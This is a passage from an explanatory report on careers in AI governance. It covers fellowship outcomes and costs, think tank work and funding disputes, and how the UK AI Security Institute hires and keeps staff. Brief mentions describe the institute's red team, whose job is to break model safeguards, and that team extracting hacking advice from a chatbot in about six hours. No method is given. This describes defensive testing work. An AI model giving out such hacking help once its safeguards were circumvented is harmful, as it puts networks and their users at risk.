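GovAI uses a stricter measure than Talos. About 60 per cent of GovAI's alumni have settled into a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, and most of the others are studying, in temporary roles or working in other fields, including AI safety. The two percentages can't be used to judge which programme is better, because Talos would count a move into technical safety as a success and GovAI would not. Talos's figure also covers only 83 people, so chance alone could move it by about ten points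 in either direction.

BlueDot Impact's figures are even harder to interpret, because its courses are open to people already working in policy and technology. It has more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It also lists dozens of well-known employers where alumni work, but some of those alumni may have had their jobs before they enrolled.

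Surveys of alumni are also biased, because people with good news are more likely to reply. *Where do MATS alumni go?* examines 123 replies from former fellows of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. It warns that successful alumni are heavily over-represented, and that alumni's opinions of how much the programme helped are not controlled estimates. ERA publishes testimonials from twelve former fellows, one of whom credits the programme with improving how a research team presented its work to AI companies. These accounts help applicants picture the fellowship, but they don't provide a success rate.

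Selection is a more serious problem than definitions or surveys. Talos picks a small number of people from a large field by testing their writing and judgement, and employers look for the same qualities, so many of these people would have done well without the fellowship. Selection also complicates Talos's view that placements greatly improve a fellow's chances of a good job. Hosts interview the fellows and choose the ones they like, so fellows with placements would probably do better than the rest even if they learned nothing from them.

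A comparison group would show how much difference the training makes. Talos could follow the applicants who reached the live interview and narrowly missed a place, then count how many had a relevant job two years later. If 35 per cent did, against 70 per cent of fellows, the fellowship would account for about half of its successes. This estimate would be rough, since the interviewers presumably chose the candidates they thought were stronger. A lottery among the last few candidates would give better evidence, though few programmes would want to fill a place by chance. None of the programmes discussed here has reported either comparison.

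Two programmes can also count the same person. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* draws on more than 600 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes. In that sample, about 32 per cent of Talos fellows and 30 per cent of ERA fellows had done another fellowship before or after. One of the three people who joined the Centre for Future Generations in October 2025 had already done a different fellowship. If that person later joins the AI Office, both programmes can claim a success, and a funder who adds up their figures will count two people entering the field instead of one.

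Over 10 per cent of the fellows in the dataset did another fellowship afterwards, which suggests that some trained people are waiting for jobs. A second fellowship may still be sensible for someone moving from general research into EU policy.

### The claim to rank second

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about hiring. One question was how people could build their skills, and 80,000 Hours listed the programmes that several respondents had mentioned, in order: BlueDot, Talos, MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Talos also says that this survey ranked it the "#2 source of AI policy talent globally", which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

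A respondent who recommends a course may not hire its graduates. The list also includes MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers rather than policy staff. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many mentions each programme received, and with 38 respondents, Talos could have finished ahead of MATS or GovAI by a single mention. The respondents ran organisations that work on AI safety, so their answers are weak evidence of what recruiters in the European Commission or national ministries think.

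The result still reflects well on Talos, a small, specialised programme that people who run organisations in the field named more often than larger and older ones. An applicant can reasonably conclude that a think tank working on AI risk will give some weight to "Talos Fellow" on a CV.

### What it costs to bring one person into the field

Talos projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and expected to train about 50 fellows a year, at a cost of roughly €50,000 per fellow. If 70 per cent of them go on to relevant jobs, as Talos reports for earlier years, that will be 35 fellows, at a cost of about €71,000 per placement.

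If half of those 35 people would have found a similar job without Talos, though, the programme brings in 17 or 18 extra people, at about €143,000 each. The figure is €95,000 if a quarter would have found one anyway, and €286,000 if three quarters would have. Nobody has measured this share, and it affects the cost per extra person more than any plausible error in the budget.

The budget also pays for other things, including the Policy Leaders Programme and alumni events, so the early-career fellowship should cost less than this. The budget was also a projection, and Talos had yet to raise part of the money. *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, an earlier appeal by Conrad, gave an annual budget of about $2.9 million for 35 to 40 new fellows, or between $73,000 and $83,000 each.

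Talos tells donors that €20,000 pays for one more six-month placement. That is a fair price for the placement, but it excludes most of the cost of finding and training the fellow, and some people who complete placements will not get a lasting job. The full cost is a better basis for comparing Talos with another programme. The full cost of GovAI's programme can't be worked out from its accounts in the same way, because the $11.9 million GovAI spent in 2025 also paid for a research institute.

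Even €143,000 could be good value if the person goes on to spend ten years supervising AI companies, but poor value if the employer had an equally good candidate waiting. One reader of Talos's appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people employers would otherwise have hired. The difference may be small for a junior think tank post with hundreds of applicants, but it should be much larger for a job that an employer has advertised twice without filling it.

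## Learning the work at think tanks and charities

People learn to change laws by working on them, and outside government they usually do so at a think tank or a charity. Some of these cover many subjects and others only a few. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), which opened in Brussels in 1983, covers AI alongside subjects such as finance and migration. The think tank interface, formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, works only on technology policy, while The Future Society and SaferAI concentrate on AI. The Centre for Future Generations covers several new technologies, including neurotechnology. In London, the Ada Lovelace Institute studies how AI and data affect society. RAND Europe, the European arm of an American research organisation, does much of its work under contract for governments.

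### What people learn on the job

Draft laws are hard to read because the meaning of one sentence often depends on several others. Suppose a draft requires AI developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. A researcher has to find the definition of a serious incident, check whether it covers accidents during testing, and look for an exemption elsewhere that cancels the duty. The researcher also has to work out when the deadline starts and which authority receives the report. Details like these determine whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins.

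The researcher then has to draft better wording. In the European Parliament, an amendment puts the Commission's text next to the proposed replacement, often with a short justification. Outsiders can't table amendments, so a think tank sends its draft to a member's office and hopes someone there will use it. In the invented example, "without undue delay" might become "within 72 hours of discovering the incident", and the author would have to change every other article that mentions the deadline. National governments agree their own version in the Council of the EU, and negotiators then bargain over the differences. After following this process once, a researcher knows roughly when a change is still possible and who could make it.

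Consultation responses go straight to officials. The European Commission publishes questions or draft rules and invites comments. A useful response answers the questions, cites the relevant article and supplies evidence or replacement wording. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, submitted recommendations for the EU's Intergenerational Fairness Strategy. This work continues after a law passes, because guidelines and secondary rules determine much of what companies must do.

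Meetings with policymakers need different preparation. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), CEPS describes how one researcher took early findings on migration to a closed meeting with a Commission director and a head of unit, and two others presented a study of Chinese economic coercion to the European Parliament's industry committee. Junior staff often write the briefing for such a meeting, take the notes and afterwards send whatever the official asked for.

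Think tanks also differ in whom they try to reach. *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a study for the French government's planning office, found that CEPS focuses mainly on the Commission, while the Brussels Institute for Geopolitics focuses more on the Council. Someone who hopes to join the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, will probably meet more useful people at CEPS.

Some issues take years to resolve. In 2024, just over 100 days into the EU AI Office's setup, the Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. In December 2025, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Matthieu Delescluse had been chosen to head the safety unit, and the scientific adviser followed in 2026. An eight-week course can't give anyone practice in returning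 to the same question for that long. It is also hard to know whether the persistence helped, since, as CEPS concedes, think tanks can rarely show a direct causal link between their ideas and later laws.

Think tank experience won't satisfy every employer. Research at CEPS might not count as the compliance experience that the AI Office wants from legal officers, but it could give the German lawyer from the earlier examples the policy analysis experience he lacked for the OECD.

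### From think tanks into government

According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Jan Brauner was the first member of the AI Office's safety unit and came from the University of Oxford and RAND. TIME's *Jan Brauner* describes him as a doctoral researcher in AI who worked on AI safety and the use of AI in public health. A policy job at a think tank would not normally provide that scientific expertise, so his move is only weak evidence that such a job would be enough to join the unit.

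Lisa Soder's career may be a better guide for policy candidates. She was acting head of technical AI governance at interface and held research fellowships at RAND and GovAI. She then became a policy officer at the AI Office, where she works on best practices for developers of the most advanced models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Soder*. But she had also published at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, which few policy researchers have done.

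Sabrina Küspert was a fellow at interface before it changed its name. According to the Bennett School's *Sabrina Küspert*, she helped to negotiate the AI Act for the Commission as a seconded policy expert, and later became a policy officer working on general-purpose AI at the AI Office. She already knew the Act in detail when the office was set up to enforce it. She and Soder had also worked at Boston Consulting Group, so it is hard to tell how much their time at a think tank contributed.

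Others stay in the sector or move the opposite way. Chloé Touzet spent five years as a policy researcher at the OECD before becoming SaferAI's head of policy, according to RUSI's *Chloe Touzet*. Maximilian Negele led European AI policy at a RAND centre, then went to Oxford and Forethought, a research organisation. He has advised senior policymakers in many governments, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Maximilian Negele* lists no government job. Officials also move between public bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from the UK's AISI to the AI Office's safety unit, and Transformer found at least two people who left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

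Nobody appears to have counted how often think tank staff become officials. Brauner, Soder and Küspert would make up about 2 per cent of a staff of 140, but that is a minimum, because many officials have no public biography. Talos's alumni figures don't show how often it happens either. Agence Europe reported that when a member of the European Parliament asked whether the AI Office had enough technical capacity, the responsible commissioner pointed to staff with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A think tank is probably not the usual way into the safety unit.

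### The dispute over money and networks

Talos Network says that most of its budget has come from Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. This dependence makes some European governments wary of Talos fellows, and Talos says some institutions may have rules against taking staff funded this way. It called its evidence early and said that the source of funding didn't decide every case. In response, Talos tried to raise €200,000 elsewhere for placements in European governments, where fellows would gain direct experience of government.

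Critics also worry, more broadly, that the same few funders and their acquaintances are gaining influence over public policy. Much of the argument concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good and now gives AI risk high priority. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to the movement. He argued that the movement's concern with catastrophe could affect how the Commission regulates companies and weaken an older tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights.

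*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that this might matter because of how effective altruists weigh risks. Its authors write for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems. They say effective altruists often multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would affect, including everyone who might live in future. If that number is large enough, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today, including discrimination or the loss of a legal right. They also point out that the probabilities are opinions, not measured frequencies. Their example of influence is from the United States. Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

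This is a serious objection to one way of setting priorities. It has less force against an official who worries that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon in the next few years, because that worry doesn't depend on counting future generations. Any safety unit would also have to work on catastrophes, since the AI Act's systemic risks include them. But those risks also include manipulation and damage to fundamental rights, and staff have some choice over how much time to give each. If a shared background makes a difference, it is most likely to affect that choice.

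A link to effective altruism can mean anything from a single grant to a firmly held worldview, and it doesn't reliably predict how strict an official will be. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses groups with ties to the movement of pushing for tougher regulation, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains of nearly the opposite, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. The movement does have personal ties to the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The safety unit's head, by contrast, had worked in digital policy for two decades before taking the job.

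Supporters of the movement reply that it has no leader and no single position. eNCA also quotes Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, who credits the movement's early work with making people take AI safety seriously. If few other funders were paying for research on the subject, a regulator that wanted experienced staff would end up hiring people who had taken this money. That could explain the links without any plan to capture the office. The Commission would still be relying on experts who trained in similar places and may overlook similar things.

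Organisations can also disclose their donors. interface's *Financial Transparency* lists each funder with the amount and the work it supports. Coefficient Giving is on the list, but gives less than Luminate, another foundation. Transformer's article on the AI Office quotes an employee of the Future of Life Institute and discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher. Disclosure helps readers judge a claim, but it doesn't make an organisation with one donor less dependent on that donor.

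Finding other donors would address the dependence more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a $129,000 grant to the fellowship, published in July, roughly a twentieth of Talos's projected budget for 2026. But the institute is also American, lobbies on the AI Act and has hosted Talos fellows, so it is hardly an outsider. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes a pooled fund for groups with a wider range of concerns about AI, but one of its supporters is an initiative of The Omidyar Group, which is also American.

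European alternatives to American funding are scarce. Silicon Continent's *Where are Europe’s YIMBYs?* compares the $550 million in assets held by the Brookings Institution in Washington with the €6.1 million held by Bruegel, the largest Brussels think tank. The author, whose own blog depended on American philanthropy, argues that the shortage of private donors worsens European policy debates. Public money is also uncertain. Blum found that the Commission had redirected grants that once supplied 17 per cent of the Jacques Delors Institute's budget. Companies will pay, but many have an interest in the result. Google gave about €1 million a year to the think tanks in Blum's sample, at least as much as all French donors together.

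Estimates of American funding depend heavily on which organisations they include. The investigative outlet Follow the Money attributed at least €115 million of about €350 million in think tank funding to American sources, according to The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels’ most influential think tanks?* (2025). Blum objected that much of this money goes to large American institutions such as Carnegie, including some with no permanent presence in Brussels. He could confirm about €4 million a year in American funding for 21 institutes that work mainly on European policy. His figure is a minimum, because many institutes don't publish amounts, but it is more relevant to a candidate considering CEPS.

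### How to judge a host

The first thing to find out about a think tank or charity is who funds it. Blum scored think tanks on how many funders they have and how many types of funder, such as governments, companies and foundations, weighting the two counts equally.

| Think tank | Funders | Kinds of funder | Score (0 to 1) | Rank out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruegel | 60 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| CEPS | 42 | 4 | 0.722 | 3 |
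| RAND Europe | 11 | 5 | 0.585 | 7 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 3 | 1 | 0.017 | 16 |

The score ignores how much each funder gives, so RAND Europe would keep its rank even if one client supplied nearly all its income. It is worth checking what share of an organisation's income comes from its largest funder. No member of CEPS may contribute more than 2.5 per cent of the think tank's annual income, but EU institutions provide over 40 per cent through grants and contracts. This could make staff cautious about criticising the Commission. The Centre for Future Generations accepts no primary funding from governments, companies or political parties, and relies mainly on two Dutch foundations. An applicant there might ask what would happen to the post if either foundation withdrew.

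Some charities have had to offer staff short, almost precarious contracts because donors preferred to fund projects, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). Applicants can reasonably ask at interview when the grant funding the job ends.

Applicants can look up a host in the Transparency Register, which lists organisations that try to influence EU institutions. The register's secretariat suspended MCC Brussels, a think tank with Hungarian funding, after a complaint that it had not disclosed its finances. The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions* reports that MCC denied wrongdoing. A junior researcher at a suspended organisation would miss many of the meetings that make the job worth taking. LobbyFacts republishes the register's data, but some of it is old. Its page *Centre for European Policy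 Studies (CEPS)* gives costs for 2019 and warns that CEPS may have overstated them.

Supervision is harder to check from outside, so applicants can ask who will edit their first draft, how often they will meet, and whether that person has followed a law from proposal to adoption. The Centre for Future Generations took three Talos fellows in October 2025 and assigned each to a team, one to work on AI scenarios and two on advanced AI. CEPS relaunched an internal academy that November to teach its researchers about EU policy and research methods. A small charity may give a beginner more responsibility but have nobody with time to correct mistakes.

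An organisation's recent publications show what its junior staff do. If only directors are named, an applicant may work there for a year and have nothing to show the next employer. It is also a good sign if the organisation has criticised someone it might prefer to please. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported, for instance, that the Ada Lovelace Institute publicly expressed disappointment when the British government renamed AISI in 2025. A candidate who wants to join the civil service later may prefer to do research rather than campaign.

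Lastly, an applicant can ask where the last five junior researchers went. Thomas Van Damme, one of the Centre for Future Generations' October fellows, stayed on as a foresight analyst (Centre for Future Generations, *Thomas Van Damme*). One success doesn't establish a pattern, so the answer should include those who left the field or are still looking for work. A former fellow may answer more frankly than the person doing the hiring.

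## How the UK AI Security Institute hires technical researchers

Unlike a think tank, a government department has to follow civil service rules on selection and pay, which make it hard to recruit people whom AI companies also want. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has still persuaded researchers to leave companies such as Google DeepMind for government jobs in London. It relied on an exemption from the usual hiring rules and an allowance on top of civil service pay, though neither would have achieved much if the work hadn't interested the researchers.

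### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. His government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and turned it into AISI that November.

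Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and co-founder, was a technology investor and an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. Few recruits will give up that much, but those who own shares in an AI company may want to ask before accepting an offer whether they would have to sell.

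Hogarth told Transformer that AISI could act like one of the "great startups within government". It began with £100 million and hired people whom other researchers already knew, including Jade Leung from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, agreed to join in December 2023. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that people often asked about the move because they were considering a similar one. His example may do more than a recruiter's promise to reassure researchers who worry that a government job will end their scientific careers.

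### Hiring without an open competition

A department must normally fill a civil service post through open competition. It advertises the post, judges the applicants against the same criteria and offers the job to the best one. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments, to exempt a post if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment lets someone take part in a government employment scheme.

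AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help in 2024. The people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI's parent department argued that the team had to set up quickly to meet an urgent goal and that it could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government.

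In response, the Commission piloted "class approvals", which let an employer fill several posts of the same type under one permission. AISI could appoint a small number of people this way if their jobs fitted the agreed description and they had passed technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly to the Commission, which checked that it was meeting the conditions. When the first appointments went well, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the department's allowance of exceptions. It has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

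AI safety is a small field in which interviewers often know the candidates, so hiring without open competition carries a real risk of favouritism. The agreed interviews should reduce that risk, and AISI advertises many technical posts publicly. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for directors and more senior officials (Pay Band 2 and above), but most researchers rank well below that level, so outsiders can check only part of the system.

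The Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, says that the arrangement did not lower standards, but the Commission helped to design it, so her assessment is not independent. The Commission's account also omits how many people AISI has appointed by exception and how long each appointment took, so it is hard to tell how close AISI came to the one-week standard.

Exceptions usually have a time limit, so candidates should ask which route AISI is using to appoint them, when the contract would end, and whether they would have to win an open competition to stay. A fixed term is probably a bigger problem for someone moving a family to London than for a researcher on two-year leave from a university.

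### What a 2026 advertisement offered

The AI Security Institute's job advert *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* was for a software engineer to build secure systems for the institute's researchers, with a deadline of 19 July 2026. It split each salary into base pay and a technical talent allowance. The last column below uses the advertised employer pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of base pay.

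| Level | Total salary | Base pay | Technical talent allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | About £21,600 |

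Staff can spend the allowance like the rest of their salary, but it doesn't count towards the employer's pension contribution. An engineer who moves from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 gets £10,000 more in salary but no increase in that contribution. If the contribution applied to the whole £145,000, it would be worth about £42,000 a year instead of £21,600. Candidates comparing AISI with a university or a company should add the employer's pension contribution to each offer, calculated only on the part of the salary that counts towards it.

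The split between base pay and allowance has changed since July. In November AISI's cyber team still had an *Expression of Interest* online with the same total salaries but higher base pay. At Level 5, for example, £1,545 had moved from the allowance to the base. Staff on the new terms would get a slightly larger pension contribution. If this is how AISI applies the civil service's annual pay rise, technical staff could go for years without an increase in total salary unless they move up within a level or to the next one. Candidates may want to ask about this when they get an offer.

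AISI sets these salaries outside the government's normal pay framework for digital jobs because, it says, the work requires deep expertise in AI. They are still low compared with pay at the leading AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn seven figures a year, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. A package of $1 million would be about five times AISI's usual ceiling of £145,000, although AISI can pay its senior leaders more.

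AISI could probably afford to raise its salaries enough to win over some university researchers, but it couldn't match the companies without several times as much money. Its *About* page listed funding of £66 million a year in mid-2026. Paying 100 technical staff the top rate would cost £14.5 million in salaries, less than a quarter of that. Paying each of them the equivalent of $1 million would cost about £74 million, more than the whole budget.

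### The selection stages

Applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a short written statement, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. They then do one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. Applicants for other jobs don't submit a written statement but may have to give a presentation or complete a take-home task.

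One advertisement gives a more detailed picture. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, was looking for people to attack the safeguards that stop AI models from helping with dangerous requests. It listed these stages, some of which AISI might skip for a particular candidate:

1. An initial assessment of the application
2. A screening call
3. A research interview
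4. A technical assessment
5. A behavioural interview
6. A final interview with senior leaders

AISI wanted both research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, and research engineers, who build the systems that run them. It considered applicants at every level from junior to principal. Suitable applicants might have trained or tested language models, published at leading machine learning conferences, or written clean research code. AISI gave these as examples and did not expect one person to have done all of them.

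The security engineering post required less specialised experience. AISI wanted a strong programmer who thinks like an attacker, and said it would teach the rest on the job. The job could suit an engineer from an ordinary software company who has never published a paper.

Candidates can tell from both advertisements roughly what to prepare. For a research post, a good project would be to build a small test of a model's behaviour with Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, and publish the code with an account of what went wrong. The Misuse Red Team advertisement mentioned Inspect, and several other national institutes use it too, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so the work could still help a candidate AISI turned down.

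Candidates can easily neglect to prepare for the behavioural interview. British civil service interviews often expect answers in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result). AISI doesn't require this for its non-technical jobs, and recommends that candidates prepare to discuss their past work and how they would approach problems in the role. Applicants to the Misuse Red Team could also expect to meet non-technical staff, so they needed to be able to explain an experiment to someone who doesn't write code.

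AISI may use AI tools to summarise applications and rank them against the published criteria, but people make every decision, and it doesn't use the tools to look up applicants online. An application that clearly addresses each criterion therefore has an advantage. Applicants may use AI too, as long as every example is true and comes from their own experience. An offer may depend on the vetting conditions for the particular post, so eligible applicants would benefit from checking them.

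### Why people accept the pay cut

Staff told the New York Times that they had chosen a "tour of duty" in government over pay packages worth millions of dollars. One attraction is early access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model might find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test it, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

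Researchers can also see companies act on their results. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who took the job instead of one in San Francisco, leads AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. In the spring, the team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

Irving expected to give up most technical research by leaving DeepMind, but later called this view a "bad take". In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving argues that safety teams inside companies tend to pursue a narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and that researchers elsewhere can try others. In the first few days of the job, officials also asked Irving to help word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

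AISI also gives staff access to large government computers, money for conferences and five days a year for learning. They can publish their work and collaborate with outside researchers. Some can work from government offices in cities such as Edinburgh or Bristol, where £65,000 buys more than in London.

Each of these attractions has limits. According to The Star, AISI's researchers don't learn how companies trained their leading models. Irving accepts that some experiments are easier inside a company, including those that need full access to a model's internal workings. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Researchers who might return to a university may want to ask how much of the team's recent work is public.

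Early access has also been less certain since the White House interrupted it for 17 days in autumn 2026. A longer interruption would damage recruitment as well as testing, because early access is one of the few things AISI can offer researchers that most universities can't.

### Staff numbers and departures

AISI said in August 2025 that it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Its home page listed over 100 technical staff in March 2026, and AISI still gave the figure as "100+" in June. The New York Times reported in May that the whole institute had roughly 100 employees, but that is probably the number of technical staff, since AISI would otherwise have lost more than half its workforce in nine months. None of these figures reflects the departures that followed.

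AISI has had three directors in little more than a year. Oliver Ilott, the first, moved up to run AI policy in the parent department in 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced him, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had founded a technology company, advised the government on AI and helped set up AISI.

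Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time, and de Zoete and Burnikell both signed as directors in November. Burnikell had been there from the start. According to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*, Burnikell entered government through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds, joined the Fast Stream and was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce. Burnikell then led AISI's research and evaluation teams. A generalist can evidently reach the top of a technical institute, which should encourage the British policy graduate from the earlier examples.

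Leung split her time for a year between being chief technology officer and advising the prime minister on AI. She gave up both jobs at the end of September and has since been vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office.

Irving's departure may be a bigger loss for AISI. Irving left to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and is starting a research charity called Resolution (briefly named Sequent). It will study alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, are among the founders, and more AISI researchers are joining them. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Some will work remotely from London, so AISI's researchers could join without moving.

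AISI now has to compete for experienced alignment researchers with Resolution, a charity led by AISI's former chief scientist. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the charity needs. The base grant alone is more than AISI's annual budget of about $88 million, although it may have to last several years. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for charities and universities but won't match the shares that AI companies offer.

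Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit junior researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and admits that hiring the people who might have taught them could reduce their opportunities. Irving still recommends AISI to people early in their careers. But anyone who applies to work with a particular senior researcher should find out how long that person intends to stay.

### Whether AISI was hiring in late 2026

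AISI had no technical research vacancies on 23 November 2026. Its careers page listed one job, for a workplace technology engineer in business operations. The Misuse Red Team advertisement had closed less than two months earlier.

A gap like this might only mean that AISI was still interviewing applicants from the autumn. The new directors may have wanted to review their plans, or the move to another department may have delayed approvals. One month is too short to call it a freeze. Even so, the Indian machine learning researcher from the earlier examples, for whom AISI was the best option, would have had nothing to apply for.

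She could still send her details to the cyber team, which was inviting expressions of interest from security experts and software engineers at all levels and promised to get in touch if a suitable job arose. Her programming would be more relevant there than her doctorate. She could also sign up for job alerts and publish an evaluation in the meantime. She would be unwise to turn down another job in the hope that AISI will advertise again in January.

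Funders have reason to be cautious when training programmes publicise alumni who joined AISI, because those people joined when it was growing quickly. If AISI now hires mainly to replace people who leave, another 50 trained researchers will mostly compete with each other for the same jobs.

### How much depends on a few people

Critics can point out that much of AISI's hiring success came from individuals. Leung helped work out the class approvals with the Commission. Irving's reputation attracted other researchers. In November the careers page still carried endorsements from Irving, labelled "Former Chief Scientist", and from Yarin Gal, another well-known scientist, labelled "Former Research Director". If people join partly because of who already works there, each departure makes hiring harder.

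The arrangements also need political support. Parliament has never passed a law establishing AISI or protecting its budget. The July 2026 reorganisation put AISI closer to the prime minister, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported, but it broke up the department that had won the larger allowance of exceptions. The Cabinet Office will need the same freedom for AISI to keep hiring in the same way. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving the old department's responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. When that department took over digital government, the change caused problems recruiting for senior roles.

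In a small sign of strain, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The delay coincided with the change of director, which may explain it. Still, AISI has no basis in statute, so annoying many MPs would be risky.

AISI's defenders have good evidence too. It has survived two changes of prime minister, including one between rival parties. Most people who left its top posts have stayed close to it. Leung is vice-chair, Irving is still an adviser and helping to find a successor, and Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Burnikell already knew the research teams. Irving says government rules became easier to deal with over time because officials gave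 AISI more freedom when they saw results.

AISI has also continued its work, publishing its tests of OpenAI's Astra models on 1 December, two months after Leung stepped down. The cyber team, at least, doesn't depend on any of the people who left. Alignment research is more at risk, because several members of one team are going to the same new employer and few people anywhere have the experience to replace them. How soon AISI fills Irving's old job, and with whom, will be better evidence of how AISI is coping than the number of staff.

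Parliament could make part of this hiring model more secure. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over model access as a gap in British AI policy. A law requiring companies to give the institute access to their models would protect one of AISI's main attractions for researchers. Their salaries, and the exceptions that let AISI hire them quickly, would still depend on ministers and the Commission.

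## Entering through other UK government digital and AI units

AISI had no technical vacancies in late November 2026, but other parts of the British government hire people to work on AI. Most of these teams build or buy software for public services. They seldom deal with dangerous capabilities, and their engineers often earn less than AISI's. But most of these jobs are in the civil service, and civil servants can apply for thousands of posts that the government doesn't advertise to the public.

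### Which teams exist in December 2026

The July 2026 reorganisation that moved AISI also split up the science department's other teams. Under the *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office too, science to an enlarged business department, and online safety to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office is now the first place to look for jobs writing AI policy.

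The culture department also took over the Government Digital Service (GDS), which modernises public services. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), whose engineers and designers build AI tools for officials and the public, is part of GDS and moved with it. The Cabinet Office is responsible for getting the civil service to use AI. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the whole reorganisation was a mistake, partly because the new minister for AI works across two departments, neither of which has GDS. The split could also weaken a useful link for applicants. As recently as June, i.AI was advertising for a recruitment team that served both i.AI and AISI.

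The prime minister's office has had its own data science team, 10DS, since 2020. Some departments have smaller units. The Ministry of Justice, for example, has advertised for engineers to join its Justice AI Unit and build tools with staff in courts, prisons and probation.

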